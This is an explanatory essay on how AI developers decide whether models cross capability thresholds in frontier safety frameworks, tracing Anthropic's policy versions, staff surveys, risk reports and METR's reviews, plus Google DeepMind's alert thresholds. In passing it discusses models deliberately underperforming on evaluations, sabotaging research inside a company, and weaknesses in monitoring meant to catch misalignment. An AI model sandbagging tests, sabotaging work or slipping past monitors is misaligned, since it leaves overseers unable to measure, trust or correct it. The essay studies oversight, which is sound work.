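# When AI developers may override their own capability threshold results

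## How capability thresholds work and where judgment enters

A frontier safety framework sets out how a company that builds advanced AI models will test them for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds one. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One such level is being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. To learn whether a new model has reached a threshold, staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Somebody in the company then makes a determination, the formal decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold. The test results inform this decision but seldom settle it, and the people deciding sometimes go against them.

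METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published the general proposal in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted developers to name in advance the capabilities they could not safely handle, test for them, and pause if their protections fell behind. Anthropic (2023) had put a policy of this kind into effect a week earlier, with METR's help. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a version that *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described as exploratory. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

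Companies could have tied their promises to training computation or risk instead of capability. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but it only loosely indicates how dangerous the model is. Risk (how likely a harm is, and how large) is closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise, while granting that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. The Forum left open how a developer should decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

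### One model, from threat to decision

An invented example helps here. A company has trained a model, Heron, and wants to release it in three weeks.

The company's staff begin with a threat model, an account of how harm could come about. After talking to outside biologists, they decide to worry about a person with an undergraduate science degree who tries to produce a known pathogen. The biologists think such people mostly fail in the lab because they have nobody experienced to tell them what went wrong. The company therefore sets its threshold at the point where the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. This threshold already depends on judgment, because the staff chose to worry about the novice rather than, say, a trained expert working for a state, and nobody has defined "significantly".

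No one can test this threshold directly, since that would mean having people build weapons. The staff instead use proxy tests, which measure a safer ability that should accompany the dangerous one. They choose ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols; BioLP-Bench, a harder test on the same subject; and a trial in which 60 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, 30 with Heron's help and 30 with only the internet. For each test they set a cut-off beforehand. This cut-off is called an indicative threshold because reaching it is inconclusive evidence that the model has crossed the capability threshold. Under the company's written rule, Heron counts as having crossed if it reaches the cut-off on at least two of the three tests.

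The expert scores in the table come from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template for companies writing their first framework, and the rest is invented.

| Test | Human experts | Cut-off | Heron, standard settings | Heron, after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 79% | 94% | 95% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 38.4% | 34% | 41% |
| Novice trial | – | success rate doubles | not run | 30% succeed, against 20% without Heron |

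Different tests could have led to a different conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that experts may misidentify the obstacle that holds attackers back, so that a model that fails the test still helps them in ways nobody evaluated. If Heron could diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, neither of the written tests would detect that ability.

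The last two columns differ because of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers may train the model to stop refusing dangerous questions, give it tools, wrap it in software that lets it work in steps (a scaffold), or let it work for longer. On BioLP-Bench, elicitation raised Heron's score from below the cut-off to above it. If the testers had stopped at standard settings, Heron would have reached only one of the three cut-offs and would have been cleared under the rule.

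Real differences can be much larger than Heron's seven points. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, that models could use on each hacking task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, the best current models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can't correct for a small budget by adding a standard allowance, because the gain from larger budgets varies sharply from one benchmark to another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM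 Evaluation*. Scaffolds cause a similar problem. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) says that published scores mix up what the model can do and what the scaffold lets it do.

The Frontier Model Forum says developers should do enough elicitation to match what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. That is sensible, but it makes the standard depend on criminals' budgets and skills rather than on the model, and staff have to guess at those too.

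Heron's company set its BioLP-Bench cut-off at the average expert's score. People in the field commonly reason that if a novice with the model still performs well below an expert, the obstacle is probably still in place. This assumes that help short of expert level is harmless. METR's template distinguishes two kinds of score and leaves the values blank for companies to fill in. An early-warning score is one below which the company feels confident that the model has not reached the threshold. A hazard indicator is the company's best estimate of how a model that had reached the threshold would score. A cautious company might set the early warning at 30% and the hazard indicator at 50%. Heron's 41% would then set off the warning but fall below the hazard indicator, and the determination would depend on which number the company had written into its rule.

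The scores also conflict. Heron beats the experts on both written tests, yet in the trial, novices who used it did only modestly better than those who did not. The trial was small, though it arguably should count for most because it comes closest to the real danger. Nine people out of 30 succeeded with Heron and six out of 30 without, a gap of 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −12 to +32. Doubling the success rate would have meant a gap of 20 points, which is well inside that range. So the trial does not show whether Heron doubles a novice's chances. It is therefore not a rule-out, meaning evidence strong enough to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. A company that demands proof of danger will interpret this result differently from one that demands proof of safety.

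Finally, someone signs off on whether the model has crossed the threshold. Who does this varies by company. According to METR's survey, the board decides at Naver and the chief scientist decides at Cohere. Outsiders may know who decides without knowing how, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults OpenAI's framework for leaving out the criteria its internal advisory group will apply. At Heron's company, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation and the chief executive signs off. If they determine that Heron has crossed the threshold, the company must add filters and monitoring strong enough to stop a malicious novice from getting useful help, and must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Suppose this work takes two months and the launch is three weeks away.

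### Overrides, declared and undeclared

After elicitation, Heron is over the cut-off on two tests, which under the company's rule indicates that it has crossed the capability threshold. An override is a determination that departs from what the pre-stated tests and cut-offs indicate.

Suppose the committee decides that the novice trial matters more than the written tests, and the chief executive signs a determination that Heron has not crossed the threshold. This is a downward override, because the company treats the model as less dangerous than its results indicate. The company may be right, and if it records that it departed from its rule and why, others can at least argue with its reasons. METR's 2023 proposal went further and allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if rivals' progress left no better option, provided that it told its employees, its board and the state authorities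 that its scaling was no longer safe.

Now suppose elicitation had raised Heron's BioLP-Bench score only to 37%. Heron would then meet only one of the three cut-offs, so under the rule it would not have crossed the threshold. The committee notes that the trial was too small to exclude a doubling and applies the threshold's safeguards anyway. This is both an upward override and a precautionary designation, because the company is acting on a crossing it cannot rule out. A precautionary designation is not always an override, however. Under METR's template, a company must add safeguards or halt whenever it cannot rule a capability out, so a company with that clause in its framework would be following its own rule by taking precautions.

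It makes sense to scrutinize downward overrides more closely than upward ones, because a mistaken downward override puts a dangerous model on sale, while a mistaken upward one wastes the company's time and annoys legitimate biologists whose questions the filters block.

The company can also reach its launch date by reinterpreting the tests or the threshold, without declaring an override.

Heron scored 95% on ProtocolQA, and the company's last two models scored 93% and 94%. The test is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule anything out. Saturation is a real and common problem. AISI encountered it when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its own hacking tasks. Developers typically respond by writing harder tests. But if Heron's company retires ProtocolQA without replacing it, Heron is over the cut-off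 only on BioLP-Bench. The rule requires two tests, so the company can determine that Heron has not crossed the threshold while fully complying with its framework, even though it has learned nothing new about the model.

Saturation was a fair reason to stop using ProtocolQA as evidence of safety, but it was no reason to think Heron safer than before. The old test may still have some use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to estimate models' ability using only their correct answers on saturated tests. Comparing answers in pairs beat the baseline prediction, but three other methods, including scoring each answer by itself, did not reliably beat it.

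Redefining the threshold would clear Heron as effectively as retiring a test. The company could decide that "significantly help" means help beyond what AI models already on the market provide, and reset its cut-offs to match the best rival, which scores 96% on ProtocolQA and 43% on BioLP-Bench. Heron would then fall below the cut-off on every test, and the next model would be compared with Heron. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of many existing frameworks, because developers who compare new models with earlier AI, rather than with people working without AI, can gradually come to treat intolerable risks as normal. OpenAI's second framework avoids this drift by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

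Under METR's template, a company keeps a public changelog of its thresholds and justifies each change, so a reader could discover that the company had removed ProtocolQA. But the reader would not know that the removal determined Heron's result unless someone scored Heron under both the old and new rules and published both results.

A company could also limit its own discretion through preregistration, writing down its tests, scoring and analysis before it sees any results. The Frontier Model Forum only partly recommends this. It accepts that preregistration guards against people adjusting the criteria afterwards, but adds that testers often discover an evaluation's flaws while running it, so fixing the plan in advance may sometimes be undesirable. Both points seem right, which is why it is hard to forbid reinterpretation outright.

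### The case for discretion and the case against

The argument for letting people depart from the scores starts with how unreliable the scores can be. Every test in the example is a proxy, and experts have to judge how closely answering questions about laboratory protocols relates to helping someone make a weapon. Tests saturate as models approach the maximum score. They can also be contaminated, meaning that a model scores well because the questions and answers were in its training data. A low score may mean that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, and a model may acquire a new kind of ability that no existing test covers. METR worried from the start that evaluations would miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms. A company that followed its cut-offs mechanically would commit itself to both kinds of error, even when the scores look fine but its biologists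 are alarmed. To treat a model as more dangerous than its scores suggest, the company has to give someone the power to override them.

The argument against is that the person making the judgment works for a company that wants to release the model. Heron's committee could have reached the convenient answer without being dishonest, because at almost every step it had a respectable reason to do so: standard settings are what most customers will use, the best experts are a fairer comparison than average ones, the trial is the most realistic test, and ProtocolQA is saturated. A committee facing a two-month delay needs to find only one of these reasons persuasive. The Frontier Model Forum describes separating the people who run the tests from the people who decide. This protects the testers from commercial pressure, but the Forum also expects the deciders to have the standing "to balance competing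 organizational priorities", so they still face that pressure. The company largely gets the benefit of a release, while much of the harm from a wrong determination would fall on people outside it, who had no say and usually cannot see the evidence.

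## Anthropic: from precautionary safeguards to staff surveys and risk reports

Anthropic has been making determinations under a written policy for longer than any other developer. In May 2025 it gave a model stronger safeguards because it could not show that the model was below a threshold. In February 2026 it again had trouble showing this, for a different model and threshold, but determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it adopted a new policy under which crossing a threshold has far fewer consequences.

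### The procedure in versions 2.0 to 2.2

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, instead required staff to argue that each model was far enough from each threshold, using whichever tests they thought best at the time. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one.

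This made overrides harder to identify, because the policy now set hardly any cut-offs in advance. Staff still set cut-offs for particular tests, but they could weigh a result above the cut-off against everything else they knew. An outsider who disagreed with a determination had to show that the argument for it was weak, which is harder than showing that a result exceeded a cut-off.

Anthropic ran a full round of tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold, meaning that it performed on relevant tests as if Anthropic had trained the earlier model with four times the computation, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements by calendar time because it had no better way. The Responsible Scaling Officer,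 the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full round. Other models needed no further testing.

Staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques a moderately resourced group could apply to it after training. They had to argue that they had considered the most likely routes to harm, that their tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. To support this argument, they tested versions of the model without its safety training. They also informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round of tests.

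If they succeeded, the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold and could keep its existing safeguards. Anthropic did not quantify this distance. The first version of the policy had included a sixfold margin in effective compute, but Anthropic removed it in version 2.0 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

If staff could not show that a model had not crossed a threshold, Anthropic would by default treat it as having crossed, as a precaution. According to a footnote, there might be a long period in which Anthropic could not rule out a crossing even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

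The results went into a capability report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to make the final determination. Anthropic generally collected comments from inside and outside experts to improve its methods later, though it expected to seek them before the decision when the stakes were high. If the two officials decided to deploy, they first had to send the decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but they did not need approval from either. Most staff received a summary of the report, some saw a nearly complete version, and the public got a summary when the model came out.

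The Responsible Scaling Officer also received reports of suspected breaches of the policy. Employees could submit these anonymously, and could take complaints about the officer to board members instead. The officer had to tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a material risk, and could leave minor ones for a quarterly summary. About once a year an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its determinations were right. Where the policy's wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the officer or the chief executive, the same two people who made the determinations, and try to clarify the text in the next version.

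In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four small lapses in following its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It fixed the elicitation problem by tracking such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the policy, lengthening the interval between tests to six months, resolving the ambiguity and dropping the margin. Each change was defensible, since rushed evaluations are poor ones and nobody knew how to measure the margin. But a policy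 gives outsiders little assurance if the company revises it whenever it fails to comply.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

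The threshold, CBRN-3, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compared what these people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they had money, up to a year, and no specialist training. The fixed date keeps the baseline from shifting over time, and OpenAI's 2021 baseline serves the same purpose.

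The system card for Opus 4, the technical document released with the model, described a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. The ranges do not overlap, so the model very probably helped, but how much is far less clear, because the ends of the ranges are compatible with a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial measured the quality of written plans, and a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

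Anthropic said it adopted the stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which it had done for every earlier model. It later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so those tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

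This was a precautionary designation, and OpenAI has since made similar ones. Version 2.2 required it, so it was not an upward override. In practice, though, the two officials could have found the model sufficiently far from the threshold by calling the trial a test of essay-writing, or by pointing out that nobody had shown the model helping anyone in a laboratory. Their decision not to do so is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that a developer can use discretion against its own commercial interest.

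The decision burdened both users and staff. ASL-3 requires defences against people who persistently try to misuse the model, and Anthropic met this requirement mainly with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model writes. Classifiers inevitably block some legitimate work, so Anthropic set up exemptions for users it had vetted. ASL-3 also requires protection of the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and other non-state thieves, which Anthropic expected to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. Staff also had to do a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

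Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But a company that says only that it cannot rule out a danger has a weak case for asking others to spend money on addressing it. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026.

Anthropic later judged that the operating costs had been reasonable. It also had time to prepare, having published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. If it had had only three weeks until launch, as Heron's developer did, it might have found the ambiguous trial more reassuring.

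Anthropic also made the safeguards slightly easier to meet shortly before it applied them. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, mainly shortened the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and also sophisticated insiders in general, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger behind CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they would be more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is plausible, but it was equally so when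 Anthropic wrote the earlier version, and the company made the change only when the standard was about to apply. Anthropic did list the change in its public changelog.

### The AI R&D-4 threshold and the staff surveys

The next difficult threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company worried less about outsiders misusing such a model than about the model sabotaging work inside the company. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security, which it already had. It would also have to write an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

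At first, Anthropic could easily rule out that a model was ready to replace a researcher if the model could not yet handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do such tasks, staff had to test for the full threshold.

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the automated tests for AI research were saturated. One test required the model to make a piece of code run faster, with a cut-off at a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. As with Heron, whether the model exceeded the cut-off depended on the choice of elicitation.

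High scores on these tests did not show that the model could do a researcher's job, because none of the tests measured whether it could manage unclear projects for weeks, know what colleagues need and notice when a plan is going wrong. Anthropic therefore surveyed its own staff. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it asked 18 heavy users of its coding tool, and none thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 people whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Anthropic again reported that none thought so, though some had initially been more positive before it discussed the question with them. Respondents estimated that the model raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%.

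On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. In the same statement, it acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

One good reason to ask employees is that Anthropic defined the threshold by a job at Anthropic, and the people who do or supervise that job know what it involves. They had also used the model for real work, which outside testers had not, and could name specific weaknesses that no benchmark would have revealed, such as trouble managing a week of ambiguous work. Because the tests were saturated, two executives would have had to decide with less information if there had been no survey.

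The objections are serious, however. Employees know what a yes would mean for the company, and many of them own part of it. Sixteen people is a small sample, and their self-reported productivity gains varied more than twentyfold, which suggests that they were not all judging the same thing. Version 2.2 also did not specify how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold, so if three people had stuck with yes, Anthropic could have treated their answers as a warning or dismissed them as a minority view.

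The follow-up is the weakest part of the method. Checking only the alarming answers for misunderstandings biases the result, though checking is reasonable in itself. Suppose that of 16 people, three say yes because they misread the question and three say no for the same reason. Going back only to those who said yes would cut the count from three to zero, while going back to everyone would leave it at three. In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic said these numbers would probably have fallen after a clarifying conversation, as they had before. If so, the survey's outcome depends on whether the company follows up.

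Anthropic supported its case with a sabotage risk report as well as the survey. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports assess whether a model might, on its own initiative, undermine the company's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already concluded that the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 with the February determination, and METR (2026) reviewed it with access to passages omitted from the public version.

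The sabotage report covered much of what the affirmative case would have covered, so Anthropic applied most of the threshold's consequences without declaring a crossing. But it treated the two thresholds differently. When it could not clearly rule out a crossing with Opus 4, it acted as though one had happened. With Opus 4.6, it found ruling out a crossing "increasingly difficult" but determined, relying partly on a survey, that none had happened. Version 2.2 required a precautionary designation if the survey was too weak to count as strong evidence that the model lacked the skills. The sabotage report was a sensible substitute, but Anthropic had promised it outside the policy and did not have to show in it that the risk met the policy's standard of "acceptable".

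### Version 3: from thresholds to arguments

On February 24, 2026, two weeks after the determination on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains AI R&D-4. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if others do not. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It also said that one company might be unable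 to put in place some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but said it preferred to admit the problem.

Four thresholds remain:

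- **Non-novel chemical and biological weapons.** This is close to the old CBRN-3, without radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections here.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** A model crosses if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Version 3.3 introduced this wording in May 2026.
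- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** This covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects.
- **Automated research and development.** For now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the last of these, as its successive attempts show.

| Version | In effect from | What counts as crossing on AI research |
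|---|---|---|
| 2.2, AI R&D-4 | May 2025 | A model can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.2, AI R&D-5 | May 2025 | Effective compute grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, but "progress" means AI capabilities overall and not the productivity of researchers |
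| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because the gains multiply. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean a gain of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold. Version 3.4 gives an example with a slower baseline, in which doubling a rate of ninefold a year would mean 81-fold a year.

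The July revision made the test narrower. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress dry up, so that models improve no faster than before. This applies even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives some grounds for expecting it to stay steady. The reasoning holds for that purpose, but the threshold now depends on the overall speed of the field as well as on what the models can do, and nobody can measure the field's speed by testing a model before release. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

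Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of a capability report for each model. In each report, Anthropic must describe the ways its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the protections in place, and the risk that remains. It must also say whether it thinks its models have crossed any of the thresholds, explain why the benefits justify the risks, and review its own conduct since the last report, including decisions to use new models internally and safety goals it missed. If it thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models pose that risk anyway, it must explain how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to press for regulation.

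The risk reports are a better record than the old policy produced, because they cover safeguards and risk as well as capability. But they also make a downward override almost impossible to define, since few cut-offs remain to depart from. Readers can only judge whether a long argument is convincing.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final determination. Their decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the comparison with rivals plays a major part in it. In other cases the two officials inform both bodies promptly after approving a report, whereas under version 2.2 they had to do so before deploying. Version 3.0 provided for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. Unredacted reports originally went to all staff with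 regular clearance. They now go to at least 200 employees, and Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

Other changes gave more people a check on the decision. Employees can now report suspected breaches to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board hears about all such reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones. Under version 3.2 and later, the Trust can demand an outside review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in the public text.

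Anthropic must obtain outside review only if its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public report leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the models have crossed the threshold. If they decide the models have not, outside review is not required unless the Trust steps in. Anthropic has sought outside reviews anyway, and the most useful criticism of its reports has come from them.

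The promise to pause changed most. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not secure a model to the required standard, it would not train models of comparable or greater ability until it could. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. However, if a rival passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

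Version 3 in effect turned this exception into the rule. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic described that situation when it explained the policy change. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, which leaves the decision to the same two officials.

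### What outside reviewers made of the risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report alongside version 3.0. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little catastrophic risk through such research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review to account for them. This exchange would have been unlikely under version 2.2, when the annual outside review covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures.

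The second report came out in August 2026 and covered models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. The report ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated.

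Anthropic also revised its view of non-novel chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the main protection it adopted for Opus 4 when it could not rule out CBRN-3. A precautionary designation protects people only if the safeguards work. Anthropic had made the cautious decision but did not know for most of a year that part of its protection was missing.

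On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Several others, about the models' motives, are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Further claims are that monitoring and other protections would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. The remaining two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately giving a model misaligned goals is low.

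METR published its review of this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That is uncomfortable for Anthropic, because each new model is likely to weaken the claim that its models' abilities are limited.

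They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Both criticisms matter more than the agreement on "low". If a method would probably have given the same answer for a dangerous model, its answer is weak evidence about this one.

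METR had seen Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public report would have been too reassured.

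Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes at Anthropic's request, none of them to the conclusions. But a company that can veto a review can also keep the public from learning that it exists, so readers cannot tell from published reviews alone how often outside reviewers agree with the company.

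METR had better terms for its next assessment, on automated research. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data as well as the private report. The company could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research by July 15, a week after Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in version 3.4.

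## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and xAI's numeric limits

Anthropic has largely stopped setting score cutoffs in advance, but Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, still use them. When a model's score reaches a set level at Google DeepMind, staff must examine the model more closely, and people then decide whether it has reached the capability threshold. xAI requires a model's score to be within a set limit before it releases the model.

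### An alarm set below the threshold

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to do so. It then runs early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities relevant to a particular level, and sets an alert threshold slightly below that level. It leaves this gap because an updated version of a model could exceed the level before the next round of testing.

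An alert threshold is therefore an indicative threshold deliberately set to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. Staff who decide that a model past the alert threshold has not reached the critical level are following the framework, so their decision is not an override. Outsiders can still ask how the company makes that decision, and whether it later changes the alert threshold or the critical level.

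Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) followed in February 2025, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) that September. The newest version listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page is *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), from April.

| Version | What sets off the alarm | What the response may include | Who approves the response |
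|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The model "passes" a set of early warning evaluations | Safeguards; a hold, or extra procedures, if safeguards are not ready | Not specified |
| 2.0 | The model reaches an alert threshold on the evaluations | Safeguards; possibly a hold; further tests if the model is far from the level | Internal bodies, with three councils given as examples |
| 3.0 | As in 2.0, but for AI research the alert may rest on the company's own rate of progress | Safeguards; further tests if the model is far from the level | No governance section |
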